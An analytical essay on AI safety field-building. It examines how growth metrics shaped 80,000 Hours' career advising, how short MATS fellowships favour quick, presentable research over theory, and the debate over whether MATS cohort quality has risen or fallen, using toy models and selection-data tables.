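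In his 2025 essay, Kidd was less apologetic about growth. He argued that even if introductory programs attract many weak candidates, standards can stay high for research grants and second-stage programs such as ARENA and MATS. Forums can moderate poor posts, and funders can slow growth as a last resort. He also doubted that growth would lower average quality, since most smart people don't yet work on AI safety. Even if it did, he expected the larger field to achieve more.

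A commenter who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, replied that filtering doesn't work that well, because people who think they deserve the field's money and jobs will resist attempts to keep them out and will learn to look like good candidates. The commenter argued that this makes every method of judging talent less reliable, and compared it to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

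A simple calculation illustrates their disagreement. Suppose 1,000 researchers each contribute 10 units a year, and 1,000 newcomers arrive who contribute 2 each. The average falls from 10 to 6, but the total rises from 10,000 to 12,000, as Kidd would expect. If the newcomers make it harder for funders and employers to recognize good work, and the original researchers contribute 20% less as a result, the total falls back to 10,000. Neither side estimated how large this drop in the original researchers' contributions might be.

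Kidd replied that he had not felt much pressure from rejected applicants to lower standards, though he acknowledged that it might come with time. His reply addresses open complaints better than it addresses applicants who learn to imitate strong candidates, whom staff could easily miss. The two also disagreed about whether MATS's cohorts had become weaker.

Relying on later programs to select people adds to those programs' work. According to the review of hiring needs, programs with thousands of applications can spend very little time on each, which may make their selection worse. An introductory course that doubles its headcount could therefore report a lower cost per participant while leaving MATS and ARENA with more applications to read and less time for each.

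### How 80,000 Hours counted career changes

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, has published a frank account of how a growth metric affected its choices. At the time, it advised people on several causes, and AI safety was one of its priorities. It has since decided to focus on advanced AI, as it explains in *80 000 hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus*.

Its main measure was the "significant plan change", which it recorded when someone switched career plans because of its work and expected to do more good as a result. An earlier definition had relied on a 20% shift in a person's confidence about what to do, which *New definition of a significant plan change* acknowledged was difficult to measure. The old rule technically covered someone who went from 80% to 100% sure of a single option, though the staff never counted such cases.

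In October 2015, 80,000 Hours began giving each plan change 0.1, 1 or 10 points according to its expected impact, because a simple count would be easy to inflate with many small changes (80,000 Hours, 2016). It then set out to triple its monthly points during 2016 and succeeded by November. That year it also gave workshops to more than 2,000 people, and its financial cost per point fell from £691 to £250.

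Most of the growth still came from smaller changes. According to 80,000 Hours' *Annual review December 2017* (2017), changes worth 1 point rose from 144 to 653 in 2016, while those worth 10 rose only from 11 to 19. The organization decided to concentrate on larger changes in 2017, yet set a target of tripling its points again. Many of its planned projects were better at finding 1-point changes, and a 10-point change typically came about two years after someone joined the newsletter.

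Halfway through the year it replaced the target with a new one of 40 changes worth 10 points, and it recorded 50. It had already stopped giving workshops in February and moved its staff to one-on-one advice, which reached fewer people but produced more points per hour. The total number of plan changes fell by 4% that year while the number of large changes more than doubled, so a funder who looked only at the total would have seen a slight decline. A university group that reported attendance would face a similar problem if it replaced a large public talk with regular meetings for its five most committed students.

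80,000 Hours lists the 2017 target in *Our mistakes* and admits that it would have been more effective for several months if it had thought more about its plans and metrics. In particular, it could have moved sooner from its general career guide to specialist articles, which were better at attracting people likely to make large changes. However, it blames poor planning as well as the unsuitable metric, and it corrected the mistake within the year.

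The points had also given too little weight to the largest changes. By the end of 2017, 80,000 Hours valued an average 1-point change at $7,000 in donations, a 10-point change at $100,000, a few exceptional changes at $1.6 million each, and one person's change at $20 million. Under the original system, 1-point changes made up 56% of all points recorded. By these dollar estimates, they made up about 20% of the total value, excluding the smallest changes, and the $20 million change made up 37%.

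80,000 Hours therefore added ratings of 100 and 1,000. The metric had previously rewarded many small changes, but the total now depended heavily on a few people. In 2018, the organization fell 487 points short of its target of 2,200 (80,000 Hours, 2019). Another 1,000-point change would have closed the gap, but it had given itself only a 25% to 50% chance of finding one. An adviser's absence may have lowered the total by another 100 to 300 points. It also thought it had applied a stricter standard to 10-point changes, reducing their number by roughly 20%.

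80,000 Hours had given some plan changes too many points. Ajeya Cotra, who worked for Open Philanthropy, questioned people behind the top plan changes in more detail about what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some gave the organization much less credit than it had claimed, and she estimated that its 2018 evaluation had overstated its impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. After reviewing its own claims, 80,000 Hours found that five changes it had once scored at 100 points or more no longer met its standard.

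It also concluded that it had put a lot of effort into the points system, which many donors didn't find useful and which often hadn't helped with its own priorities. Donor demand therefore seems a poor explanation for the target, though the staff may have expected donors to want the number.

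## Short projects and research output that is easy to show

A program can admit the right people, keep them long enough and still lose much of its value if they work on the wrong projects. Fellows and mentors usually choose a project in the first few weeks, knowing what the fellow will need to have produced by the end. Even if funders don't care which project they choose, that knowledge can push fellows toward work that is quick to finish and easy to show.

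Programs report what their fellows produce. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS advertised its papers, its citations and an h-index of 37, up from 32 in an earlier notice. An h-index of 37 means that 37 of its papers have at least 37 citations each. A fellow who spends three months thinking and publishes nothing adds nothing to these figures, even if the thinking leads to excellent work years later. Mentors have no obvious reason to care about MATS's h-index, but they and their fellows want papers for their own reasons.

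### From the research plan to the next job

The autumn 2026 program at MATS lasts ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4. The main phase of the winter 2023–24 round was the same length, and fellows wrote a research plan about a month in. According to MATS's review of the round, they later presented their findings to peers and professional researchers, and many applied to continue their projects. Fellows therefore had about six weeks to carry out the plan, minus the time spent preparing the presentation and any application.

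Six weeks may be enough to run an experiment if the method and code already exist, but it is rarely enough to discover that the original question was confused and replace it with a better one. Someone who makes that discovery in week seven may have learned more than anyone else in the cohort but will have little to present. The audience sees many projects in a short time and can take in a graph or a working demonstration much more easily than an explanation of why someone changed their mind.

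Fellows apply for an extension toward the end of the main phase, so assessors have to judge projects that are about two months old. In its review of the extension that followed the winter round, MATS proposed more help with writing papers and some loose project milestones timed to conference deadlines. These would suit a fellow with a paper to finish, but not one who is still working out a research question.

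Fellows also need jobs after the program. One group of mentors in MATS's *Summer 2026* program told applicants that its fellows often receive funding to complete their projects, "usually leading to a (co-)first author paper", and often move on to organizations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. An employer can see a first-author paper on a CV in seconds, but would have to talk to a fellow at length or trust their mentor to find out whether they spent the summer thinking well.

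These pressures can change which project is best. Suppose a fellow can choose between a safe project, with a 90% chance of a result worth 1 unit by the last week, and an open question that will produce nothing to show by then. With a six-month extension, the open question has a 30% chance of an answer worth 10 units. Without one, the fellow has to drop it. On average, the safe project is worth 0.9 units, and the open question is worth 3 units multiplied by the chance of an extension. If fellows with nothing to show have less than a 30% chance of an extension, the safe project is better, even for a fellow who cares only about the value of the research.

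A commenter on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* suspected that fellows would always neglect workshops on AI safety strategy because they had to compete for extension funding. Kidd agreed that they competed, but said the pressure might no longer be that great because MATS had accepted 75% of the last cohort.

This is good evidence against fierce competition, because at most a quarter of the cohort applied and was rejected. Another commenter asked what percentage had applied. The success rate among applicants was 75% if the whole cohort applied, and about 94% if only 80% did.

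But we can't tell from either rate what happens to fellows with nothing to show. Suppose 80 fellows in a cohort of 100 have a presentable result and 20 do not. MATS could reach 75% by accepting 75 of the 80 and none of the 20, which would make the open question in the example worth nothing. If it accepted three-quarters of both groups, the open question would be worth 2.25 units, far more than the safe project. Fellows also choose their projects months before the decision, so their choice depends more on the rate they expect than on the true rate. And a generous extension only postpones the job search, though six more months may be enough to turn a slow project into a paper.

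### Time to think without results

Richard Ngo, a MATS mentor who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote in the same discussion in November 2025 that fellows' careers "will benefit most from legible projects", even when their mentors want them to spend their time thinking carefully. A large majority of the projects at the latest cohort's poster showcase had struck him as fairly shallow investigations. He accepted that deep scientific work is hard to complete in three months, but he saw few projects that were even heading in that direction. He said he had only skimmed the posters quickly, and any deep thinking behind a simple result may not be visible in a poster.

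Ngo contrasted this with his own internship under Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher. Ngo spent the three months basically just thinking about AI safety, and wrote some blog posts but nothing particularly easy to show. He believed the internship had nudged him toward thinking more deeply, though he found it hard to say how much it had contributed.

He dated the internship to 2017. The Org's career profile, *Richard Ngo*, instead lists an internship from July to September 2018 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Evans worked, and a job at DeepMind starting that October. If that is the same internship, he got a good job within weeks despite having little to show for it. But the field was much smaller then, and a fellow in 2026 competes with many more people who have papers.

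For his most recent MATS cohort, Ngo had picked people who seemed happy to think for the whole program without much pressure to produce something visible. He didn't yet know how it would go. Even if these fellows do very well, it will be hard to tell whether the freedom to think helped, because he chose people who were unusually indifferent to that pressure.

According to MATS's *Richard Ngo* page, his mentees may work on almost anything, but they must still aim for "a clear conceptual understanding of something interesting". There are no required qualifications, but he is excited about applicants who have written great blog posts or done creative projects. So even a mentor who doesn't want fellows to worry about visible output considers some of it when choosing them, and it is hard to see how else he could judge a stranger's thinking.

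Such places seem scarce. One applicant with no PhD, no coding skills and no background in AI replied to Ngo that it had been "incredibly difficult" to find mentors with room for someone who wanted to think, write and be challenged until they had a thesis worth pursuing. Most mentors seemed to want help testing specific hypotheses.

Mentors may have good reasons for this. In *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, a forum post from early 2023, the researcher LawrenceC observed that almost everyone starts with poorly thought-out research ideas and gets better with practice. A beginner with three free months might spend all of them on a bad idea, whereas a small experiment that fails in the second week leaves time to try something else. Ngo had a computer science and philosophy degree from Oxford before his internship, and what worked for him may not work for most newcomers.

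### Experiments, theory and the streetlight

If short programs favor projects with quick results, they will probably favor experiments over theory. Some theorists think this has already happened to the whole field. John Wentworth, who has mentored at MATS, opened *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would become a mature science with a shared approach and then progress much faster, but by then he considered that hope "basically dead".

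He argues that work on easy problems comes to dominate because it spreads better among researchers. He imagines a newcomer, Carol, who turns to one of the hard problems, sees no way to begin and flinches back to something easier. No funder or program has to pressure her. A commenter doubted that this happens, since people in the field earn respect for pointing out new difficulties. That may be true of established researchers, but a fellow who identifies a new difficulty and makes no progress on it still has a weak application for an extension.

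Earlier in 2024, commenters had argued about the same issue under a post on the skills that technical AI safety needs. The post defined technical AI safety as research that mainly studies current AI systems. One critic replied that newcomers should hear the drawbacks of such work. It is easier to make progress on than theory and has more funding, people and feedback, but the critic thought it inevitably meant searching where it is easiest to look.

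The main reply was that feedback makes research better, and that nobody can tell in advance which research will be useful. The commenter expected the most useful results to come from people who tried something extremely simple, got a surprising answer and followed it up. On this view, researchers should look at many things and test their ideas against reality as quickly as possible. A fellowship full of small experiments would suit that strategy well.

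The critic conceded that working on simpler problems probably builds skills and tools that will help with the harder ones later. But the critic argued that researchers should then be moving steadily toward the harder problems, and saw little sign that they were, or that they worried about not doing so. The other commenter answered that only 100 to 1,000 people worked on interpretability full time, which was why many questions had not yet been studied. The critic wanted much more money to go to talented newcomers who would tackle the core difficulties independently, even at the expense of existing research.

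The case for feedback is strong, but it covers only part of what makes a project easy to show. An experiment can prove a researcher wrong, whereas a citation or a job offer mostly indicates that other people liked the work. A fellow can produce an attractive graph that tests no interesting prediction, and a theorist can write a proof that anyone with the training can check. Good theory and good experiments could both do well if programs rewarded fellows for testing their ideas, but rewarding whatever an outsider can judge quickly will hurt some careful experiments as well as theory.

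A commenter on Kidd's essay worried about where AI safety nonprofits get their feedback. Startups eventually learn from customers whether they are any good, but these nonprofits mostly hear from funders, AI companies and influential people in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to the commenter, the companies also largely decide what is prestigious there. An experiment that was useful to a company could therefore win approval from all three groups, regardless of whether it improved safety.

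Legibility also has some value of its own, because policymakers can't act on research they don't understand. An organizer of ILIAD, a conference that Wentworth had cited as a good example, rejected his sweeping dismissal of mainstream research. The organizer didn't consider alarming demonstrations of AI behavior deep science, but thought they probably had much more influence on policy.

Theorists who are free from such demands can also go wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was a center of theoretical work on alignment for many years. A researcher it had once supported credited it with important progress but thought it had become something of an echo chamber, partly because it paid too little attention to earlier research.

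MATS has moved from theoretical mentors and research agendas toward empirical ones, a change Kidd called "an increasing pivot." A commenter on *Simon Lermen's Shortform* (2025) counted five mentors in the latest program's "Agency" track and said only two of them, Ngo and one other, worked on the basic principles of agency. The commenter put the number of such mentors in an earlier cohort at about six, but wasn't certain which cohort it was. These are small numbers, and some theorists may have been listed in other tracks.

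The shift alone doesn't show that measurable work crowded theory out. Good theorists may have stopped applying to mentor, or the field may now contain more experimenters. One critic accused MATS of kicking out nearly all the mentors working on the real problems and replacing them with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd answered that the critic meant two mentors in particular, one of whom seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow to train. He said it had been a tough decision, informed by a committee that included experts in their field and by feedback from past fellows.

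The critic later called the original comment low-effort and praised MATS as exceptionally well run, but still said Kidd had a responsibility to choose better priorities than the field as a whole. If most experts undervalue theory, a committee of experts will too. The committee could still be right, and neither side gave evidence that would settle the question.

Kidd thought the balance might shift again as AI systems improve. If AI agents can do more of the routine experimental work and make theoretical ideas easier to test, people who are good at coming up with such ideas will be in greater demand. A ten-week project could then get further on a hard question than it could in 2023.

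### Papers as a check at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, whose teams often work part-time and remotely, has tried not to make publication a goal. In an exchange about the camp's fundraising, one organizer wrote that the organizers didn't push participants to submit papers to highly selective journals or conferences. The camp was for people on the edge of the field who wanted to learn by doing and find out whether the work suited them. The organizer treated papers as part of a "sanity check" on past camps, in which a fall in papers, grants and jobs compared with earlier camps would have been a reason for concern.

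Goodhart's law is a good argument for this arrangement, because the number of papers should remain a fairly reliable sign of how the research is going as long as nobody at the camp is trying to raise it.

However, the critic in the exchange had already noticed an apparent decline. All but two of the papers listed on the camp's fundraising page dated from 2021 or earlier. One of the two had appeared in a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop. The organizer replied that much important AI safety research was not initially peer reviewed, pointed to about 50 outputs, including forum posts, and invited the critic to do the full comparison. That comparison would have to account for how long papers take and how many people attended each camp. The check is weak unless the organizers make the comparison themselves and decide beforehand how large a decline would worry them.

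The critic defended peer review as a basic test that work is new, clearly written and above a minimum standard, and said conferences had also been useful for meeting experienced researchers. The critic had no time to read posts in many different areas and so had to rely on other people's judgment, as most funders do.

The critic compared one camp project with a post of their own, estimating that the camp team had spent 24 person-weeks on something slightly worse than what the critic had produced in nine. A team member put the figure at 12 to 15 person-weeks and said the team were beginners who had spent much of that time learning the subject. Output per week is a sensible way to compare research groups, but a poor way to judge a camp for beginners because it counts time spent learning as waste.

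### What early results predict

The case for rewarding visible results is much stronger if they predict who will do good research later. A reviewer can learn something about an author from a few minutes with a paper, but perhaps not much. LawrenceC mentions that a preprint server twice rejected Neel Nanda's work on grokking, in which a model suddenly learns a general rule long after memorizing its training examples. An updated version later won a distinction at a major conference. Three reviewers of a paper from Redwood Research initially scored it 3, 5 and 9. If reviewers disagree that much, whether a fellow's first paper is accepted may depend partly on who reviews it.

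A bad short project can also give a misleading impression of someone's ability. In the same post, Beth Barnes describes a research internship in which she spent most of the summer stuck on what she thought was a deep problem with an algorithm, but was actually a bug she had introduced at the start. She concluded that she wasn't suited to technical research, but by 2023 she was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where LawrenceC also worked. The post is meant to encourage people who have had setbacks, so it features those who went on to succeed. Many others may have had a bad summer and been right to leave.

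As a manager, Barnes found even long work trials hard to interpret. She mostly wanted to know how fast people were improving, but they started with different skills. Their performance also seemed to depend heavily on things like whether they worked from the office and how much attention she had given them. Similarly, in a ten-week fellowship, a fellow with an attentive mentor and a ready-made project may finish a paper while a more promising fellow does not.

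*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* quotes an anonymous senior researcher who offers the closest thing to a measurement. The researcher listed people they had met before 2021, including 60 who were junior and already motivated by AI safety. For each one, they guessed how promising the person had seemed at the time, then rated how promising the person seemed now, often after searching online for what they had done since. On a ten-point scale, the ratings rose by an average of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.37.

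The tiny average change means that the researcher was neither too generous nor too harsh overall, but someone who gave all 60 people the same score could also get a tiny average change. The standard deviation is more useful for judging whether the researcher could tell people apart, and it has to be compared with the spread of the ratings. Most scores were between 5 and 8, so a typical change of more than a point is large.

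If the early and later ratings were equally spread out, with a standard deviation of σ, the correlation between them would be 1 − 1.37²/(2σ²). The researcher didn't report σ, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Standard deviation of the ratings (σ) | Implied correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.06 |
| 1.25 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 2.0 | 0.77 |

If the 60 scores had been split evenly among 5, 6, 7 and 8, σ would be about 1.12 and the correlation about 0.25. Some scores fell outside that range, so the true correlation could well be higher. The first impressions may therefore have been nearly useless or quite informative.

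Early impressions seem to have been worst at identifying exceptional people. The two people the researcher now rated highest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Those with the highest first ratings mostly stayed promising or slipped a little. The researcher thought an AI safety organization would more likely than not hire the ones who stayed the same, but that they probably wouldn't become top researchers. A funder might conclude that early impressions predict placements better than they predict outstanding research, but two people are far too few to establish that.

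The method has other weaknesses. The researcher guessed the early ratings years later, already knowing how people had turned out, and probably remembered them as too close to the later ones, which would mean the true changes were larger. There was also only one rater, and someone else might have judged people much better or worse. The early ratings were based on meetings, often only one, so they can't show how well three months of research would predict the later ratings. Mentors see much more of a fellow than that, though at MATS even their ratings were only weakly related to the coding scores that helped fellows get in.

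The later ratings also favored visible work. Someone who had published papers or joined a well-known laboratory would have been easy to find online, while someone who had spent those years on a hard question and published little would have looked less promising than they were. A better test would need people who know the subject to read the later work closely, including that of fellows who had nothing to present at the end of their program.

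## The dispute over the quality of MATS cohorts

In November 2025, Ryan Kidd and Oliver Habryka disagreed about whether MATS fellows were getting better or worse. Kidd wrote in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Habryka, who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, had just argued that a growing field can't simply filter out weak candidates. He was astonished by Kidd's claim and said it was "very very obvious" to him that the quality of the median participant had fallen continuously over the last few cohorts.

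By Kidd's account, MATS's figures were improving, but by Habryka's, the quality they were meant to measure was getting worse. Outside observers would see this disagreement if the metrics were distorting the program, but they could also see it if Habryka was mistaken, or if he and the mentors wanted different things from a fellow.

### What each of them claimed

Habryka said that by the end of a program, half of the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, and that they lost interest when he talked about AI strategy. He granted that they might be better machine-learning researchers than the early cohorts, but thought they were obviously worse contributors to the field. He had assumed that the staff saw the decline and accepted it in order to have larger cohorts. Kidd's confidence worried him more, because applicants are trying to impress MATS and so have a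 strong incentive to learn to pass its assessments.

Kidd replied that MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first program with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. It accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. He said placements, coding-test scores and mentors' ratings of fellows had all consistently increased, though he had no charts ready.

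Kidd thought, from his own experience, that the claim about half of the fellows was wrong. But he would have bet that, compared with three years earlier, the average fellow spent much more time on machine-learning experiments than on reading about strategy, which he considered good. MATS had often tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but fellows were less interested in them than in its seminars. When Habryka guessed that ratings were rising because more mentors just wanted machine-learning skill, Kidd called this explanation "basically correct" and described the trend as "a feature, not a bug".

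They largely agreed about how the fellows had changed but disagreed about whether the change was a decline. Habryka later explained that he had been thinking of people he would want to hire at Lightcone. He felt much less strongly about how much the field as a whole needs people who care about existential risk. Richard Ngo, the mentor who had found most of the fellows' projects shallow, doubted that caring about the risk was the right test for technical researchers. He would rather have people who want to understand very deeply how intelligence works, but he didn't get the sense that many fellows wanted that either.

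An alumnus of the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts was less pessimistic than Habryka, guessing that quality had gone down slightly. The alumnus thought the 2023 cohort had more very incompetent people, but also a few who were more impressive than almost anyone in the 2025 cohort. Some 2025 fellows seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it, and a significant minority had apparently pre-ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the subject. This is one person's impression, and the alumnus may have been harder to impress after two more years in the field.

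Kidd and Habryka could both be right if one was thinking of totals and the other of the median. Kidd said the share of fellows with a strong "Connector" disposition, roughly a gift for theoretical ideas, seemed to have fallen, while the number of such fellows had generally grown. Suppose 18 fellows in a cohort of 30 understand the case for existential risk, and later 45 in a cohort of 100 do. The median fellow in the later cohort doesn't understand it, but the field gains more than twice as many people who do.

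### Why a lower acceptance rate doesn't settle it

Another commenter objected that, without several more assumptions, the acceptance rates weren't evidence against the claim that quality was falling. Kidd replied that he hadn't offered them as counterevidence on their own and just liked to give the full picture.

The acceptance rate depends partly on whom MATS counts as an applicant. It was 4.3% including people who completed only the first stage, and about 7% among those who completed every stage. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and the additional applicants may have been stronger or weaker than the earlier ones. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 returning applicants for summer 2026, about 26% of the total. Someone who gets in on the third attempt adds three applications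 and one acceptance.

Habryka raised a more basic objection about adversarial selection, in which applicants learn to look like what the selectors want. Fiercer competition gives them more reason to do this, so he regarded the falling acceptance rate as the premise of his argument.

A simple model shows how a program can become more selective and still end up with weaker people. Suppose MATS scores all applicants and accepts the highest scorers. Let r be the correlation between applicants' scores and their research quality, and let i be the average score of those accepted, in standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. If scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution, the average quality of those accepted is r × i standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. The acceptance rates below are real, but the correlations are invented.

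| Case | Accepted | r | Average score (i) | Average quality (r × i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 33% | 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 2025, score equally informative | 4.3% | 0.5 | 2.12 | 1.06 |
| 2025, score less informative | 4.3% | 0.2 | 2.12 | 0.42 |

In the last row, applicants have learned to raise their scores without becoming better researchers. The program is nearly eight times as selective and its fellows' average score has almost doubled, yet they are worse researchers than the 2022 fellows. Greater selectivity would stop helping once r fell to about 0.26. Even with r at 0.5, the later fellows would be worse if average applicant quality had fallen by more than about half a standard deviation.

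Kidd also expected MATS fellows to have more impact on average than participants in SPAR, the larger remote program. Habryka readily agreed. His claim was that selection at MATS had become less reliable, not that it was worse than useless, and comparing MATS with a different program in the same year can't show whether its selection had declined.

### What the ratings show

Mentors' ratings come closer to measuring what fellows can do. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, part of its unsigned May 2026 analysis of selection data, gives average ratings for four cohorts on a ten-point scale.

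| Cohort | Fellows rated | Mean rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

Of the cohorts in the table, only the first three had taken part when Kidd said that ratings had consistently increased, and their ratings had risen and then fallen. He may have meant earlier cohorts, which the analysis leaves out, or a different set of ratings. But the table doesn't show the continuous decline that Habryka described either.

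The analysis calls the ratings "remarkably stable", which understates the rise in the last cohort. The increase from summer 2025 to winter 2026 is about two and a half times its standard error, as estimated from the spread of the ratings, so it probably isn't just chance. It could still come from a change in who the mentors were. Mentors may also judge fellows against others they have recently worked with, in which case average ratings would stay much the same whether or not fellows were improving.

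Mentors rate each fellow on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment. If fellows have become better at machine learning and worse at understanding the problem, the first two ratings should have risen and the other two fallen. MATS hasn't published separate averages for the four ratings, and they might not settle the question. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. A mentor who admires a fellow's experiments tends to rate that fellow's safety knowledge highly too. A second factor accounts for another 21% to 23%. It could be the contrast between skill and understanding that Habryka had in mind, but MATS doesn't explain what the factor consists of.

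MATS did find one result that fits his description. Among fellows admitted to the last three of these cohorts, those with higher coding scores received somewhat lower ratings for mission alignment (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). However, selection alone could produce this pattern, since weaker programmers presumably needed stronger mission alignment to get in.

Kidd's other two measures are harder to check. MATS's published placement figures rose only from 78% of the alumni who answered its 2024 survey to about 80% in its later notices, and the two figures use different definitions. MATS has not published average coding scores by cohort, though the last three cohorts took the same test. Those scores could have risen just because MATS had more high scorers to choose from, and within cohorts, higher scores were not associated with better ratings.

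### The quarrel over two mentors

A commenter named Jeremy accused MATS of kicking out nearly all its mentors who worked on what he saw as the real problems. His wider point about growth was that it is hard to get other people to work on the right problem, because they drift to something easier and ultimately useless.

Kidd said that the charge was essentially about two mentors, and he thought both did important research. Both had a lot of support from PIBBSS, another AI safety research program, and he had offered to help them hire, including through MATS's alumni database. He acknowledged that choosing the experts who advise on mentors introduces some bias, and he invited nominations.

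Jeremy confirmed that Kidd had the right two people in mind and said he knew no details of the decision. Within hours he had disowned the tone of his comment and said it had received too many upvotes because it was political and aggressive. He still objected to deferring to committees. He thought a good defense of a research priority has to be about the research itself, and he credited Kidd and his colleagues with being willing to argue on those terms.

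Little support remains for the original accusation, because nobody showed that MATS dropped either mentor because the work was hard or because it would place few fellows. MATS could not have met every mentor's request anyway. According to *MATS mentor selection*, 87 prospective mentors applied for winter 2024–25 and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to admit 80.

The same post describes selection as a "chain of trust" in which MATS chooses advisers, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, with MATS overseeing every stage. Kidd has defended admissions by saying that mentors pick the fellows, which is true, but MATS has a large part in choosing the mentors. If the advisers prefer experiments, they will probably choose mentors who run experiments, and those mentors will want fellows who can run them too.

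### Six possible causes

A shift in mentors' preferences toward research execution is the best-supported cause of the change, because Kidd accepted that it had happened. An applicant to the summer 2024 program reports something similar in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*. Mentors were most interested in the applicant's two projects on removing dangerous knowledge from models and testing how well models act on their own. They asked little about a survey paper on AI deception or about software engineering, which suggests that they wanted relevant research experience more than general coding ability.

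Mentors do seem to care somewhat about safety, though. Applicants to the summer 2026 program ranked AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking by how well it matched a reference list. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth of applicants as people they might take, compared with 3.8% of the bottom fifth. Much of the gap arose because low-scoring applicants seldom reached the mentors. Among finalists for empirical research, applicants whom mentors ranked outscored those they didn't in about 61% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The summer 2026 program also came after the dispute, so mentors may have cared less in 2025. Like Habryka, Chris Ackerman argued for stricter filtering of fellows on AI safety, in an internal memo that the analysis mentions.

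Applicants do try to game the tests, but how much difference this makes is unclear. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* includes "Cheated" as a possible result, for applicants whom MATS flagged for misusing AI tools, and MATS's coding data include the same label. MATS also found that returning applicants did better than first-timers mostly by getting through the earlier stages, and that the gap narrowed a lot among those who reached the mentors. Returning applicants may have learned how to fill in the form, or the people who came close the first time may have been the most likely to try again.

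If gaming had been growing, applications should have become worse at predicting how mentors later rated fellows. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* provides a weak test, in which applications explained 8% of the variation in ratings at first, then 34%, then 26%. That isn't a steady decline, but each model covered only 37 to 58 fellows, too few to rule one out. The alumnus's memory of fewer very weak people also fits badly with gaming, which should have let in more of them.

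Habryka compared the problem to a market for lemons, where buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so they offer only an average price and sellers of good cars leave. A strong candidate might similarly decide not to compete with applicants who only look strong, especially since the applicant for summer 2024 spent 31 hours on the process. A field-builder in the discussion replied that investment banks, consulting firms and trading firms all face applicants who game their criteria, and seem to do fine. They conceded that the problem may be harder in AI safety, because feedback about who is doing useful work is so poor.

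Habryka also blamed employers. He argued that the organizations that just want machine-learning researchers have the most money and offer some of the best-paid and most prestigious jobs in the world, so a program that works as a hiring pipeline will attract people who want those jobs. He expected this to produce good staff researchers but fewer people who could lead an organization. The alumnus likewise suspected some fellows had heard that MATS would look good on PhD or lab applications.

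Kidd's figures on alumni limit how far this can go. About 80% work on AI safety, and 27% of those are at for-profit companies, which comes to 22% of all alumni. Some of these companies are small, so the share doing safety work at the largest labs must be lower still. Kidd put the share working on capabilities at leading labs at about 2%. A table in MATS's alumni survey appears to contradict him by listing 50% to 100% of respondents from each cohort at a "frontier lab", but the column probably counts something broader, since nearly all of the same respondents also worked at an AI safety organization. Even if few alumni end up at the big labs, many applicants may hope to, and nonprofits that run experiments want similar skills.

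Another commenter guessed that MATS had used up its best source of committed people. Its first cohorts could draw on everyone who had cared about AI safety for years, and most of those people have since applied. This would lower the share of committed fellows even if selection worked perfectly. Suppose 60 people a year become deeply committed to AI safety and want to do a fellowship. A program with 60 places a year could fill all of them with these people, but a program with 200 could fill at most 30%.

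MATS's data on applicants are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The table in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows the share with doctorates rising from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, though the text beneath it describes the opposite trend. The summer 2026 figures account for only three-quarters of applicants, so they can't extend the comparison. More doctorates could mean more qualified newcomers from outside the field, but the table doesn't show how long applicants had cared about AI safety. A used-up pool would also explain why the alumnus met fewer outstanding people, but not why there were fewer very weak ones, which stricter screening could explain.

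The whole field has also moved toward experiments, and MATS, which defers to a committee of experts, may simply have followed. Kidd thought Habryka was seeing the effects of this shift. But MATS is large enough to influence the field as well. In a discussion of governance careers, a commenter on MATS's report on its winter 2023–24 program argued that fellows' research interests are not fixed but depend on the program and its selection process.

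Nobody in the discussion gave evidence for the remaining possibility, that MATS chose these fellows because of the figures it reports to funders. No one described MATS changing its admissions or its mentors to raise a placement rate or any other number for a grant application, and Habryka's account of the incentives was about employers and applicants.

The closest anyone came to blaming metrics reported to funders was a commenter who wrote that an organization wanting to grow a lot depends mostly on Open Philanthropy, whose worldview the commenter considered closely related to Anthropic's. The commenter added that a skeptic could say scarce safety money was paying to recruit and train people for very rich companies. If so, the influence would come from the funder's beliefs and could affect MATS even if it never reported a placement. *MATS mentor selection* explains the chain of trust partly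 to give funders confidence in the process, which shows a concern with what funders think of how MATS makes decisions rather than with a metric.

### Data that would separate the causes

Habryka wondered whether MATS had ratings over time for each mentor, which would be the most useful missing data. Suppose ten mentors give their fellows an average of 7.5 in one cohort. In the next, they give 7.2, while 20 new mentors, who care only about experiments, give 8.0. The overall average rises to about 7.7, though every mentor who has seen both cohorts may think the second one weaker. If returning mentors' ratings also rose, the change in mentors could not fully explain the increase. Returning mentors may grow stricter or get better at choosing fellows, so it would help to have them also score old applications with the dates removed.

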